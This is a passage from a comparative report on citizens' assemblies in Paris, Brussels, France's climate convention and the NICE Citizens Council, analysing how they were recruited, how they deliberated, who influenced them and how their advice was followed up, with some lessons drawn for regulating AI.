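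The cohort held 44 hearings for that bill. The largest group, 16, were with staff from five of the city's own departments. Eleven were with people who spoke for associations or sat on other participatory bodies, seven with academics, six with people from other local or national administrations, and four with elected politicians of differing views. The members concluded that Paris should improve its existing schemes before inventing new ones. That is sensible in a city with so many schemes, but it is also what one would expect from people who learned about the subject largely from the staff who run them. The published text does not show which explains the conclusion. The bill leaves its costs "subject to a funding decision", so adoption did not guarantee the money.

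### After the 2026 election

Parisians elected a new council in March 2026. On 29 March its 163 members chose Emmanuel Grégoire as mayor with 103 votes, according to Ville de Paris' *Emmanuel Grégoire officially elected mayor of Paris* (2026). He succeeded Anne Hidalgo, whose administration had launched the assembly. AP's *Emmanuel Grégoire becomes the new mayor of Paris* (2026) describes him as a fellow Socialist. Because the same party stayed in charge, the change of mayor is a milder test of the assembly than a hostile majority would be.

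Even so, the new administration bypassed the standing assembly for its first big exercise in deliberation. The city was dealing with sexual and other violence against children in its after-school services, so it convened a one-off convention on protecting children and organising the school day. Its members, 80 parents of schoolchildren drawn by lot from 1,500 volunteers, worked in May and June 2026 (Convention citoyenne, 2026). The council debated the results on 15 July.

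In his reply (Ville de Paris, 2026), the mayor accepted the parents' finding that the present school timetable does not work and promised to change it in September 2027. He did not choose among the scenarios they had proposed, which the parents themselves had said needed more work. He announced talks with parents, teaching staff and unions, after which the city would present one or more options. School councils would then vote, as national law requires.

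The parents' convention made its recommendations three months after the mayor's election, whereas a standing cohort takes a year. The convention needed less time to learn the subject because its question was narrower and its members all had a child at school. A body of 100 Parisians chosen to resemble the whole city would have had fewer people who knew the school day at first hand. A standing assembly loses part of its purpose when the executive passes over it on urgent matters, though it is understandable that a new mayor with an urgent problem preferred a fresh group.

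It is unclear whether the assembly has continued. On its earlier schedule, a fourth cohort would have begun in autumn 2025 and a fifth in autumn 2026. The city's preview of the July council session, Ville de Paris' *Suivez en direct le Conseil de Paris de juillet 2026* (2026), covers the parents' convention at length but does not mention the assembly. The first progress report on the third cohort's bill was due that summer. Paris had listed the assembly among its commitments to the Open Government Partnership, an international scheme in which governments promise to be more open, and Open Government Partnership's *Paris citizens' assemby* gives October 2026 as the end date.

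The assembly's right to bring a bill is less secure than its existence. The council's founding decision of 2021 established the assembly, but the right to bring a bill depends on the council's rules of procedure, which each new council adopts. The 2026 council debated its rules on 15 July in a one-hour slot. A majority that wanted a weaker assembly could leave the article on citizens' bills out of the new rules. The members would still meet, but they could no longer bring a bill to a vote.

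### How a Brussels committee comes about

The parliament of the Brussels region changed its rules in December 2019 to allow deliberative committees. Each has 15 members of parliament and 45 residents chosen by lot, who need not be Belgian. The committee considers one question and writes recommendations. The residents hold an advisory vote on each recommendation, and the members of parliament then hold the deciding vote.

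Parliament can open a committee on its own initiative, and residents can request one by collecting 1,000 signatures. Brussels has about 1.2 million inhabitants, so this is a smaller share of the population than East Belgium's old 100-signature threshold. A successful petition still needs politicians' approval. Citizens suggested the subject of noise from motorbikes and scooters, and the Bureau, parliament's steering body, decided on 25 January 2023 to take it up. The committee's report (Parlement bruxellois, 2023) is dated 28 June, five months later. A more recent committee, on how to keep the city clean, followed two citizen-led proposals. An enlarged Bureau examined them, and the full parliament then voted on whether to create the committee, according to The Brussels Times' *Parliament will ask citizens to examine how to clean up Brussels*.

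In Brussels, a petition puts a subject before politicians, who can decline it. This is a weaker trigger than Vorarlberg's signature rule, but it is more than Parisians have, since no number of signatures obliges the Paris assembly or the mayor to consider a subject.

### The 5G committee of 2021

The first committee dealt with 5G, the fifth generation of mobile phone networks. Parliament appears to have picked the subject itself, without a petition. Brussels had one of Europe's strictest limits on radiation from phone masts, 6 volts per metre, and operators said they could not run 5G properly under it. Residents were divided. In March 2021 protesters argued that 5G would double the city's data traffic and digital energy use during a climate crisis. "Stop 5G" stickers had appeared on lampposts, and conspiracy theories about the health effects were spreading online.

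The committee was asked to recommend how Brussels should introduce 5G, taking account of the environment, health, the economy, jobs and the technology. It ran from 29 April to 5 June 2021, according to Participedia's *Deliberative Commission on the deployment of 5G in the Brussels Region* (2021), which left just over five weeks between the opening session and the recommendations. Members met mostly at weekends. The Brussels Times' *Brussels first citizens' committee to tackle 5G issue* reports that the first meeting only covered how the committee would work, and that experts explained what 5G is and took questions the following Sunday.

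They supported 5G, with looser radiation limits. *Brussels inches towards easing 5G radiation rules* (2021), a trade-press report from two days later, said the limit could more than double and called this good news for operators. For comparison, The Brussels Times' *Brussels' citizen committee brings city one step closer to 5G rollout* put the standard in neighbouring Flanders at 20 volts per metre and the World Health Organization's recommended maximum at 41.2.

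Parliament's rules oblige it to follow up a committee's recommendations or justify a refusal, and to report back six to nine months later. For the 5G committee, the report was due between early December 2021 and early March 2022. *Suivi des recommandations édictées par la commission délibérative* (Plovie, 2022) is parliament's published report on a later committee, about residents' role in managing crises. The 5G recommendations needed a change in the law, which took longer. The regional government was still revising the limits when Coma, in *Reconciling 5G and sustainability in Brussels*, urged ministers to consider the environmental cost first. His opinion piece seems to date from early 2022, about when parliament's nine months ended.

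The revision also involved more than changing one number, because the government's draft would amend the region's 2007 law on radiation and its laws on environmental permits and on air, climate and energy. The EU's register of technical rules holds the draft in several languages, including Romanian (Guvernul Regiunii Bruxelles-Capitală's *Proiect preliminar de ordonanță de modificare a ordonanței din 1 martie 2007*).

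The committee's advice was still relevant after the nine months, because the old limit was still in force and new technology had not made the recommendation to raise it outdated. The members had been asked about the strength of the field around a mast, and a limit on that applies to whatever equipment the operator installs. If they had been asked to approve a particular make of antenna, a year's delay could have made their answer useless. Few questions about AI centre on such a stable quantity, so a five-week committee followed by a year of law-making might work for phone masts but fail for AI agents.

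The committee's recommendations suited the operators. Coma, an opponent of the rollout as planned, thought that "corporate desires to deploy 5G" lay behind the revision of the limits. This overlap is not evidence that the industry steered the committee, since the members could have decided for themselves that the region was too cautious once experts had told them what other places allow. Whether the industry influenced them depends on who chose those experts and what the experts said.

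### Politicians in the room

The professional politicians who make up a quarter of each committee are a more obvious source of influence. They know the subject, the procedure and one another, and are used to winning arguments. They could carry more weight than their share of seats because they are confident in discussion, know what the government will accept, and cast the only binding votes. A citizen who hears a member of parliament call an idea unworkable may drop it before it reaches a vote.

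Another good argument for the design is that a politician who has spent several weekends with 45 residents, and has voted for the recommendations in front of them, will find it awkward to ignore those recommendations later. In East Belgium, relations improved only once politicians and citizens began to meet regularly, whereas in Brussels they meet from the start.

It is still unclear how these effects balance out, and there is little evidence from Brussels. The committee on motorbike noise attached to its report the early drafts of its recommendations, the later proposals with their amendments, and an evaluation, so anyone can compare the first versions with the last and see which ideas weakened. This comparison would show where a politician openly amended a text, but not where a citizen never wrote an idea down because a politician in the small group had frowned at it. To measure that, organisers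 would have to run some groups without politicians on the same question and compare the results.

### Keeping people or keeping a procedure

| | Paris | Brussels |
|---|---|---|
| Who deliberates | 100 residents, all replaced after about a year | 45 residents and 15 members of parliament, with a new draw for each question |
| Who sets the question | The members, from a short list, or the city executive | Parliament, on its own initiative or after a petition |
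| Deliberation | About a year | Just over five weeks for 5G |
| Official answer | A council vote within weeks | A report from parliament within six to nine months |
| What lasts between questions | City staff, progress reports and a forum for former members | The rules, and parliament's own staff and files |

The Paris assembly is less permanent than its label suggests, because its members serve for only a year. In that time they can take on two subjects, as the second cohort did with streets and homelessness, and use what they learn about the city's budget or legal powers for both. Their experience then leaves with them, unless they return to the forum. The permanent part is the administration, which belongs to the executive that the assembly is supposed to question.

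Brussels loses more experience after each question, because the 45 residents go home after a few weeks and the next group starts from nothing. The 15 politicians partly make up for this because they stay in parliament and can remind colleagues what the committee recommended, although they can lose their seats at an election. The arrangement also costs little to maintain, since there are no members to recruit or pay between questions.

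Its low cost may help the Brussels procedure survive. The Brussels parliament elected in June 2024 approved the committee on cleanliness, with only the two members from the N-VA, a Flemish nationalist party, voting against. A standing assembly needs someone in power to renew its members every year, so a mayor can in practice suspend it by letting a year go by, whereas the petition procedure can go unused for two years and still be available when 1,000 people sign.

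## France's climate convention: an assembly that ended with its report

The Citizens' Convention for Climate, France's best-known citizens' assembly, brought together 150 people chosen by lot in 2019 and 2020 to plan how the country should cut its greenhouse gas emissions. After nine months they submitted 149 proposals and disbanded. The convention had no second cohort like the one in Paris and no standing procedure like the one in Brussels. The government reconvened the members once, for a weekend in February 2021, to grade how it had handled their proposals.

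The convention grew out of the Yellow Vest protests. In November 2018 protesters began occupying roundabouts across France over a planned rise in the carbon tax, lower speed limits on country roads and tax cuts for the rich. President Emmanuel Macron responded with a national debate of some 10,000 local meetings, and an activist group called the Gilets Citoyens pressed him to add a citizens' assembly. His office said that Ireland's assembly had inspired him, The Irish Times reported.

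On 25 April 2019 Macron announced the convention and promised to submit its proposals "without filter" to a referendum, a parliamentary vote or direct regulation. In exchange he wanted texts ready to become law. That July the prime minister set the task in a letter to the convention's host, an advisory chamber called the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE). The convention's members were to find measures to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Pech and Pisani-Ferry (2020), in *Citizen’s Climate Convention*, point out that this task was unusual, since most earlier assemblies had settled a single controversy or stated general principles. Pech co-chaired the committee that ran the convention, so he was assessing his own work.

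### How the members reached 149 proposals

The organisers generated 300,000 phone numbers at random, reached 11,400 people and picked 190 candidates to fill quotas for age, gender, education, region, type of settlement and job. They did not ask what candidates thought about climate change, and the people who accepted were more worried about the environment than the French in general. These details come from *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022), by some 30 researchers, including Landemore, who sat in on the sessions. There were 159 people counted as participants, and 104 of them came to every session. Participants received 84 euros a day, plus help with childcare and lost income. The whole process cost 6.7 million euros.

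The members met from Friday to Sunday and worked in five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and work. Between sessions, technical advisers assessed their ideas and legal advisers rewrote them, and the members then adjusted the results. The organisers had planned six sessions, ending in early February 2020, but added a seventh at the members' request. A transport strike delayed the fourth session, and the Covid lockdown postponed the last to June.

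At that last session the members voted on 150 measures in 44 blocks. They rejected only one, a cut in the working week from 35 to 28 hours. Most blocks won between 85% and 100% of the vote, although a lower speed limit on motorways got only 60%. Giraudet and colleagues think voting by block raised approval, because members could reject a measure only by rejecting everything grouped with it. Each member had worked on only about a fifth of the proposals, so members often voted yes out of trust in another group.

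The members could ask for referendums too, but 60% to 80% of them voted against holding any on the technical measures. Some doubted that the public would be as well informed as they were, or thought people would use the vote to judge Macron. Many dreaded having to campaign. The members wanted referendums only on two changes to the constitution and on making "ecocide" (severe damage to the environment) a crime.

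### From the protests to the 2021 law

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Protests from November 2018; Macron announces the convention on 25 April 2019 |
| 2. Question set | July 2019 |
| 3. Members recruited | August and September 2019 |
| 4. Deliberation | 4 October 2019 to 21 June 2020 |
| 5. Report | 21 June 2020 |
| 6. Official answer | Macron's speech on 29 June 2020; the government's bill on 10 February 2021 |
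| 7. Decision in force | Parliament agrees on the law on 20 July 2021, with many decrees still to follow |

Macron answered in eight days, accepting 146 proposals and rejecting three: the lower motorway speed limit, a 4% tax on dividends and a new preamble to the constitution. But he accepted the proposals only in principle, and ministries then spent more than seven months deciding what each measure would become. The bill is therefore the better date for the official answer, which came more than 21 months after Macron announced the convention. The delay did not make the advice obsolete, because cars, boilers and farms emitted much the same gases in 2021 as in 2019.

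The two sides also understood "without filter" differently. The report of the Convention citoyenne pour le climat took it to mean that the executive would pass on the proposals without rewording or adapting them, but the government drafted its own bill from them. No French president could have kept the promise as the members understood it, because parliament can amend any bill, and the National Assembly alone received over 7,000 amendments to this one. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) calls the episode a cautionary tale about a state promising what it cannot deliver. Even the constitutional change Macron supported, adding climate and the environment to Article 1, never reached the voters, because he could not get the backing he needed in parliament.

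### How many proposals survived

Published counts differ widely. Natura Sciences (2021), a French environmental news site, reported the government's own figures in its coverage of the final session. Réseau Action Climat, a network of environmental groups, had checked an earlier government list, and its findings appear in CDURABLE.info's *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020). *Lobbys contre citoyens* (Verheecke and Petitjean, 2021) compares the best-known proposals with the draft bill. The most recent count is in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), which the European Climate Foundation commissioned.

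| Count | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Government, February 2021 | Lists each accepted measure as done or under way, by any route: budget, recovery plan, decree or bill | 75 done, 71 under way |
| Réseau Action Climat, December 2020 | Compares 51 measures that the government listed as fully or partly carried out with what the members had asked for | About 30 fall well short |
| Verheecke and Petitjean, early 2021 | Compares 19 flagship proposals with the draft bill | 5 absent, 3 reduced to nothing, 7 weakened, 4 postponed |
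| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | Traces the recommendations over the longer term | 20% implemented, 51% implemented in modified form |

The government's two figures add up to 146, the number of proposals Macron accepted, so by its own count it had abandoned none of them. Verheecke and Petitjean counted only prominent proposals, which are the most likely to meet resistance, so their list isn't representative of all 149. The 2025 study is the best guide because it covers all the proposals and leaves time for decisions to take effect. By its count, the government carried out about seven in ten proposals in some form, but only two in ten as the members had written them.

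These proposals are hard to classify, even for a careful assessor. Solange Martin and Patrice Geoffron, who belonged to the support group of technical advisers, graded the government's response measure by measure for the members' final session. Their *Tableau du Groupe d'appui* (Martin and Geoffron, 2021) lists seven verdicts for a single proposal on limiting advertising: two parts carried out, two partly carried out, one replaced, one passed to the European level and one refused. One of the parts listed as carried out is a rule against putting leaflets in letterboxes without consent, but the bill only tested it for three years in places that volunteered. The carbon label for products is also listed as carried out, although the members wanted it by 2024 and the bill delayed it until five years after the end of a trial.

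Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation. For example, the members wanted to oblige all owners to renovate badly insulated homes, but the draft bill placed obligations only on landlords. The government also responded better to detailed proposals, which is a drawback for AI, where the details of a recommendation are likely to go out of date first. The study also found that several of the proposals had not been part of the political debate before the convention. This is better evidence of influence than a count of adopted measures, which ministers may have planned anyway.

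### Grades without consequences

Towards the end of the process, some members founded an association, Les 150, to monitor what happened to their proposals. The CESE had promised to support them. In the autumn of 2020 the government invited members to several meetings about the bill, including one with Macron in December. A week after the government submitted the bill, a parliamentary committee heard a group of members by video, according to the minutes in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de membres de la Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2021). None of this gave members the right to be told why each rejected proposal was refused, a right that East Belgium's decree guarantees.

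The prime minister's letter had provided for one more meeting, which took place online from 26 to 28 February 2021 with 123 members registered to vote. Giraudet and colleagues report the average grades, out of 10.

| Question | Average |
|---|---|
| The government's follow-up to the proposals | 3.3 |
| How far that follow-up allows the 40% cut to be achieved fairly | 2.5 |
| The convention's contribution to fighting climate change in France | 6.0 |
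| How far citizens' assemblies can improve democratic life | 7.6 |

About 20 members gave zero to measure after measure, even where the advisers had found that the government had followed the proposal, which suggests a protest vote. Removing 20 zeros would raise the first average only to about 4.2. The members rated citizens' assemblies highly in the same session, so they were not simply disillusioned. Natura Sciences reports that no theme scored above 4.1 and that the weakened ecocide measure scored 2.7.

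The grades created no new obligations. Parliament already had the bill and debated it without the convention's members, who did not meet again officially. One member of parliament, Paula Forteza, put a written question to the government about the broken promise on behalf of a citizen. She renewed it in January 2022, and it lapsed that June when her term ended. At least six former convention members joined political parties and ran for office, and some won seats, but no institution retained their experience from the convention.

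### Who shaped the proposals

The prime minister nominated the two co-chairs of the governance committee, both from think tanks, and they chose 13 colleagues from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities. Two convention members joined them in rotating seats. The committee invited the speakers, mostly at its own discretion. Giraudet and colleagues found that it did not always explain its choices or separate academics from campaigners, and that it ignored some members' requests for particular experts. Speakers with opposing views took turns but could not challenge each other's evidence. One co-chair also addressed the members as an expert.

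The committee may have influenced the members most by limiting what they discussed. It organized the five groups around how people use energy, which left the role of nuclear power largely out of the debate, although nuclear plants supply most of France's electricity.

The members overruled the committee on the carbon tax. In the first session, 72 of 136 members surveyed favoured raising it to limit emissions. At the second session, a few members angrily interrupted a panel of economists, saying they were not there to make up for the government's failures, and the convention never returned to the subject. This is good evidence that the organisers did not control the result. It also means that a few members removed an option that about half of those surveyed had supported.

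The six legal advisers had no precedent in other assemblies, according to Giraudet and colleagues. Members could reject legal wording that misrepresented their meaning, and in an online session they rejected five of 95 texts. They also ignored some of the lawyers' advice. Martin and Geoffron record that the lawyers thought the dates for selling more goods without packaging were probably unrealistic, but the members kept their target of 50% by 2030. The government cut the target to 20% and applied it only to larger shops.

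The technical advisers and outside speakers probably had more influence on the substance. Of 63 members surveyed at the seventh session, 27 (over 40%) said the speakers had proposed measures they had not thought of, and 16 said the same of the legal and technical advisers. Giraudet and colleagues call this role limited, which seems to understate it, and conclude that the members remained responsible for the result. Still, experts are there to provide new ideas. The members also went against most expert suggestions on speed limits and the food industry, so they were not just approving what they heard.

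### Lobbying after the members went home

The organisers encouraged members to meet businesses, unions and politicians between sessions. From the sixth session, they closed the group discussions and drafting to outsiders to protect the text from pressure. This may have been less necessary than they thought. In a report for the Observatoire des multinationales, a group that investigates large companies, Verheecke and Petitjean found that business leaders did not seem to take the convention seriously at first. The lobbying they document came mostly after June 2020 and mostly targeted ministries and the media.

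Airlines had help from the state's civil aviation authority, which estimated that the proposed charge on plane tickets would cost 3 billion euros and eliminate 70,000 jobs. The industry repeated these figures widely, while critics objected that the estimate left out the benefits. The government then made the charge depend on a future European agreement. In November 2020 the advertising industry held a conference with policymakers, and Mercedes Erra, a senior executive at the advertising group Havas, later said the industry had managed to "convert" the politicians. The draft bill replaced a ban on advertising high-emission products with one on advertising fossil fuels, which companies hardly advertise.

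Verheecke and Petitjean found one case of a company approaching members directly. In October 2020, the aircraft engine maker Safran invited several of them to visit a factory, at the suggestion of a member of parliament from Toulouse. The convention had already voted, so the visit could not have changed its proposals, though it might have softened members' public criticism.

The public record is incomplete. France's register of lobbyists lists contacts only after the fact, so lobbying during the parliamentary debate of spring 2021 would not appear until April 2022. One firm declared contacts with several ministries about the convention without naming its client. The report shows that industries wanted weaker measures, had access to officials and got much of what they wanted, but it does not prove that lobbying caused each change. The pandemic had given ministers other reasons to spare airlines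 and carmakers, and Martin and Geoffron note that freedom of expression and property rights were obstacles to a broad limit on advertising.

The timing still favoured the companies. In the months between the report and the bill, airlines and advertisers had paid staff lobbying the ministries, while the members had a new association and occasional meetings. Opponents did not need to influence the convention to weaken its proposals, because it had ended and could no longer defend them.

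### The case for a single purpose

Pech and Pisani-Ferry argue that the "without filter" promise gave the members a sense of mission and made the media and interest groups pay attention. Of the members still serving at the end, 94.4% had missed at most one of the seven sessions. Berghmans, Rüdinger and Saujot (2020), in *La Convention citoyenne sur le climat*, also credit the nine months of work with showing that lay people can master the technical detail. A permanent panel probably could not get a president to attend a session, or ask people for so many weekends year after year.

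People who accept a seat also agree to a fixed end. Many members refused to campaign in a referendum because they had not signed up for it, and some would probably have turned down an open-ended role from the start. But the government could have let the members go in June 2020 and continued the follow-up by giving an independent office the job of publishing reasons for every change to their proposals. Giraudet and colleagues similarly call for rules that let members know in advance how officials will handle their proposals.

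Ireland has kept more experience between assemblies. A constitutional convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chairman sat from December 2012 to March 2014, and a Citizens' Assembly began in 2016 to consider five subjects, including abortion and climate change. More assemblies have followed. Each body had its own members and then dissolved, but civil servants provided the secretariat each time, so organisers could draw on earlier practice. The government made a modest promise it could keep, to answer every recommendation, and reserved the right to decide which ones to put to a vote. Giraudet and colleagues count three referendums that followed, and voters took the citizens' advice in two of them, on same-sex marriage and abortion. In March 2024, however, voters rejected two amendments on family and care that followed an assembly on gender equality, after the government had changed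 the wording.

France has since moved closer to the Irish model. The CESE hosted a second national convention, on the end of life, and a third, on schools, in 2025. Its staff drew a lesson from the first convention and asked less of the citizens in the later ones. At a planning meeting for the second, a senior CESE official said that this time the citizens would give a political answer and not write a law. The head of the third convention's governance committee told its members the same on their first day.

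## The NICE Citizens Council: a standing panel inside a technical regulator

Unlike the assemblies in East Belgium, Paris, Brussels and France, which advised politicians, the Citizens Council at NICE, now the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advised experts. NICE is the British public body that tells the National Health Service (NHS) which new drugs and treatments are worth paying for. Between November 2002 and November 2015, the Council, a panel of about 30 members of the public, advised NICE on the values behind those decisions.

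NICE compares treatments using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in perfect health or two years at half of perfect health. Staff divide a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings. While the council existed, NICE generally accepted treatments costing less than £20,000 per QALY and normally turned down those above £30,000. The calculation can't settle whether a year of life counts the same at 20 and at 80, or whether the NHS should pay more for a drug because the disease is rare. Atkinson and Sheard recount in *NICE*, their 2025 history of the agency, that Tony Culyer, an economist central to its early thinking, told colleagues they were making such choices on society's behalf.

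There were also political reasons for creating the council. NICE had refused to recommend a flu drug and was resisting drugs for multiple sclerosis and Alzheimer's disease. The government feared that the public would not understand why, and its health strategy chief, Chris Ham, pressed NICE to involve citizens. The opposition politician Liam Fox said that ministers were already hiding behind NICE, and that NICE was now hiding behind the council as a "second figleaf". Patients worried that the council would have too little power. *NICE proposals for citizens council condemned by patients* (Gulland, 2002), published in the week after the launch, reported that they had called it a "toothless tiger".

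### Recruiting by advertisement

NICE considered drawing members at random from the electoral registers, as courts do for juries, but chose to advertise. In August 2002 it placed notices in eight national and more than 70 regional newspapers. About 35,000 people enquired and 4,437 returned a form. NICE's consultancy, Vision 21, then used a mix of random selection and telephone interviews to fill the 30 seats, a health minister told parliament that December (Hansard (2002)). The consultancy balanced the group by gender, age, social class, ethnicity, disability and region. NICE excluded people who worked in the NHS, private medicine, the healthcare industries or patient groups, according to HSJ (2002), a magazine for health managers. Members received £150 a day.

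A two-stage lottery reaches people who would never have thought of applying, whereas NICE's pool contained only people who had seen an advert and cared enough to fill in a form. Quotas could give that pool the right number of pensioners or Londoners, but they couldn't add people with no interest in the NHS. People invited by lottery can also refuse, which narrows the difference, but an advertised panel still has less claim to represent people who do not volunteer.

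Members served for three years, with a third leaving each year. The first ten to leave were chosen by lot before the May 2004 meeting. NICE wanted to stop members from becoming "institutionalised" and losing their common-sense view as they learned more about health policy. East Belgium also overlaps its members' terms, but to preserve experience.

At first the council met for three days twice a year, or up to 18 days in a full term. By 2015 it usually met once a year for two days, or six days in a term. Members of the French convention spent about 21 days on a single subject. By comparison, later members of the NICE council had little time to build up knowledge, even though their panel was permanent.

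### From citizens' answers to rules for drug committees

NICE decided what to ask, and its questions were general. Haslam (2016), in *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements*, slides by NICE's then chair, explains that topics usually came from the agency's advisory committees when they ran into a value judgement in their work. The council's questions included these:

| Meeting | Subject |
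|---|---|
| November 2002 | What NICE should consider when judging clinical need |
| November 2003 | Whether a patient's age should count |
| November 2004 | Drugs for extremely rare diseases |
| 2006 | Health inequalities |
| June 2007 | Patient safety |
| January–February 2008 | Whether the severity of a disease should count |
| November 2008 | When to depart from the cost threshold |
| May 2010 | Incentives to improve health |
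| November 2011 | How to value future costs and benefits |
| January 2013 | Benefit, cost and need in social care |
| May 2014 | Trade-offs between equity and efficiency |
| November 2015 | Using anonymised data from care records |

The council had no say on individual drugs. NICE's leaders did not want it second-guessing the appraisal committees, which already had patient representatives. Norman Daniels, an American philosopher whose work had influenced NICE, objected that deliberation was not genuine unless the public considered individual cases. The arrangement had the practical advantage that no drug had to wait for a meeting of citizens.

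After each meeting, NICE published the council's report for comment and then took it to its board. In 2005 the board combined what it had learned into 13 principles in *Social value judgements*, a document that committees were to use when appraising any treatment. A second edition followed in 2008.

The question of age shows the route working. The council met in Sheffield in November 2003 and heard speakers on both sides. The economist Alan Williams argued for discriminating against older people, since they had already enjoyed more years of health, and reckoned that he convinced about a third of the members. By the end, all the members agreed that age should count in some circumstances, according to the summary of their report (NICE Citizens Council (2003)). In the 2008 principles, NICE warned committees against refusing care simply because of age, but allowed them to consider it where it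 reliably indicated risk or the likely response to treatment. A committee could therefore restrict a drug that trials had shown to be dangerous for people over 75, but not exclude them to save money. That position remains in NICE's manuals, according to the review *Age equality in UK healthcare policy and decision-making* (2026), so committees have had a settled answer for every drug for well over a decade.

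Over three days from 31 January 2008, the council considered whether the severity of an illness should count. Its report, *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (2008), records a first vote in which 20 of the 26 members present thought that it should, three disagreed and three did not know. The final vote was 24 to 2 in favour. All 24 wanted committees to use their judgement to weigh severity, because building it into the QALY would make the calculation harder to understand and might count severity twice. Members had also filled in the health questionnaire that underlies many of NICE's calculations. A cheerful member who used a wheelchair received a negative score, meaning a state worse than death, and the council asked NICE to review the method.

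The report was due to go to the board in September 2008, about seven months after the meeting, but severity does not appear in any of the eight principles that Haslam presented in 2016. NICE took other approaches, starting with 2009 guidance that let committees approve some life-extending drugs for dying patients above the usual threshold. It has since adopted a "severity modifier", a formula that gives extra weight to treatments for severe conditions, which is close to the option that all 24 members had rejected. The citizens' advice did not bind NICE, which may have had good reasons to depart from it, since a formula is easier to apply consistently than a committee's judgement.

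*NICE and Fair*, a 2019 study by Victoria Charlton, finds that NICE did not update the principles after 2008 and that fixed decision rules gradually took over from committees' judgement. Her later paper, *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, notes that these rules favour groups such as the terminally ill and people with rare conditions. The council had discussed rare diseases in 2004, but nobody was required to consult it again when the rules changed.

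Accounts of the council's influence vary. *Extending life for people with a terminal illness*, a study of public attitudes, describes NICE's social values as coming mainly from the council's work. *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health* lists the council as one input alongside government policy, research, consultations and the experience of board and committee members, with the board having the final word. Culyer admired the council but thought it had probably changed little, "if anything", in the board's decisions. He thought its main use was to reassure the board when citizens agreed with it. Such reassurance is valuable to an agency that refuses drugs to sick people, but it is much less than setting the agency's values. Peter Littlejohns, NICE's clinical director, recalled that the appraisal staff already had their own procedures and resisted "woolly social values".

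### What the evaluators saw

NICE brought in an Open University team to evaluate the council. *Citizens at the Centre* (Davies, Wetherell and Barnett, 2006) covers the first four meetings, from November 2002 to May 2004. The team filmed the sessions, watched NICE and Vision 21 at work and interviewed members. They measured how people took part in the first three meetings, but ran out of time to do the same for the fourth.

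The first meeting, in Salford, went badly. NICE asked 30 strangers what it should take into account when making decisions about clinical need. The question had no obvious limits, and on the second day the members sent the facilitators out of the room to work out what NICE wanted from them. NICE's managers later cited this as proof of the council's independence, but it is at least as good evidence that the question was too vague.

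NICE and the facilitators changed the format, and Davies and colleagues found encouraging results when they measured the second and third meetings. But NICE had asked the evaluators for feedback between those two meetings and used it in the redesign, which makes it harder to credit the improvement to the members' growing experience.

Although recruitment was balanced, the four members from ethnic minorities spoke significantly less than average. At one meeting, a member complained that minorities and disabled people used their status when it suited them, and most of the room clapped. The group put off discussing it. Ela Pathak-Sen, NICE's project manager, thought such uncomfortable moments were necessary for NICE to learn how people really thought. But she also remembered upset members talking to her in the toilets, and a panel learns little from members if they stop speaking in meetings.

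The evaluators also noticed that members tended to behave like students in front of the expert witnesses. Members enjoyed the work, and several looked for other ways to take part in public life. But Davies and colleagues concluded that the first four reports would disappoint anyone looking for citizens' values that had been reasoned through and reconciled. This judgement covers only the early years. The 2008 severity report, with its clear vote and reasons, comes much closer to that standard.

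NICE worried a great deal about "capture", its term for members repeating what the agency wanted to hear. It hired Vision 21 partly to keep its distance, and held the meetings in public. But NICE still set the agenda. Davies and colleagues trace the kinds of question the council received to NICE's view of itself, its existing dealings with interest groups and its need to answer hostile critics.

Later meetings show how much the agenda mattered. In 2008 NICE offered the council two ways of handling severity, and a NICE technical adviser taught members how the QALY worked. Members still criticised the questionnaire, and the topic partly followed their earlier suggestion of a formal discussion of the QALY. In 2015 NICE asked about the ethics of using anonymised care records, but treated the decision to pool and analyse them as settled because it was government policy. The NICE Citizens Council's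 *What ethical and practical issues need to be considered* (2015) therefore gives detailed advice on consent and security for a practice that members had no chance to reject.

### Why it stopped and what replaced it

The council's last report covers a meeting on 10–11 November 2015, although Atkinson and Sheard write that the council stopped meeting in 2014. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting*, a later study, found no sign of any meeting after November 2015. NICE never formally abolished the council but removed it from its website around 2019. In January 2020, NICE replaced *Social value judgements* with a new set of principles.

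Nobody publicly explained why the council lapsed, and those involved disagree about the reason. Littlejohns thought there were only so many general questions to ask, while Culyer thought plenty of interesting ones remained. Some key staff had left, and the Labour government that had championed citizens' juries lost power in 2010. Cost may also have been a factor. The evaluators put it at just under £470,000 between 2002 and 2004, and Culyer called the council very expensive. No law required NICE to keep convening the council, so it could stop without having to defend the decision.

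NICE replaced the council with NICE Listens, which it runs through outside contractors with a new sample of the public for each topic. Staff, the board and partner organisations identify the topics, and the results go to NICE's executives and board. Atkinson and Sheard date the programme to 2019, but NICE was still consulting on it, under a provisional name, in December 2020. The gap between the two schemes was therefore at least five years.

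Like the Brussels committees, NICE Listens keeps its procedure but changes its participants. Its first announced topic was health inequalities, which the old council had discussed in 2006. NICE has also used it to ask the public about severity, including how to redesign the modifier. Returning to these topics was reasonable, since public values can change and NICE's rules had changed. It also weakens Littlejohns's explanation, because NICE still needed answers to questions the council had already considered.

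### What an AI regulator could borrow

NICE's model is useful for AI because citizens settle a general question of value once, and experts apply the answer to cases as they arrive. Citizens could set limits on officials' emergency powers over AI in the same way. In routine work, inspectors might repeatedly find hiring tools that are more accurate overall but worse for one small group. They could send that problem to a citizens' panel once and use its answer for every later tool. A gap like the seven months between NICE's severity meeting and its board's discussion would then not delay individual decisions.

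In 2015 just over half the council had no concerns about NICE using anonymised care records, while the rest had some. Members were sharply divided over whether patients who refused to share their data could be denied a treatment still under evaluation. They trusted the NHS and universities more than companies. Questions about AI will often combine personal data, private companies and a benefit that people want, so a panel on AI may also split and leave the decision to officials.

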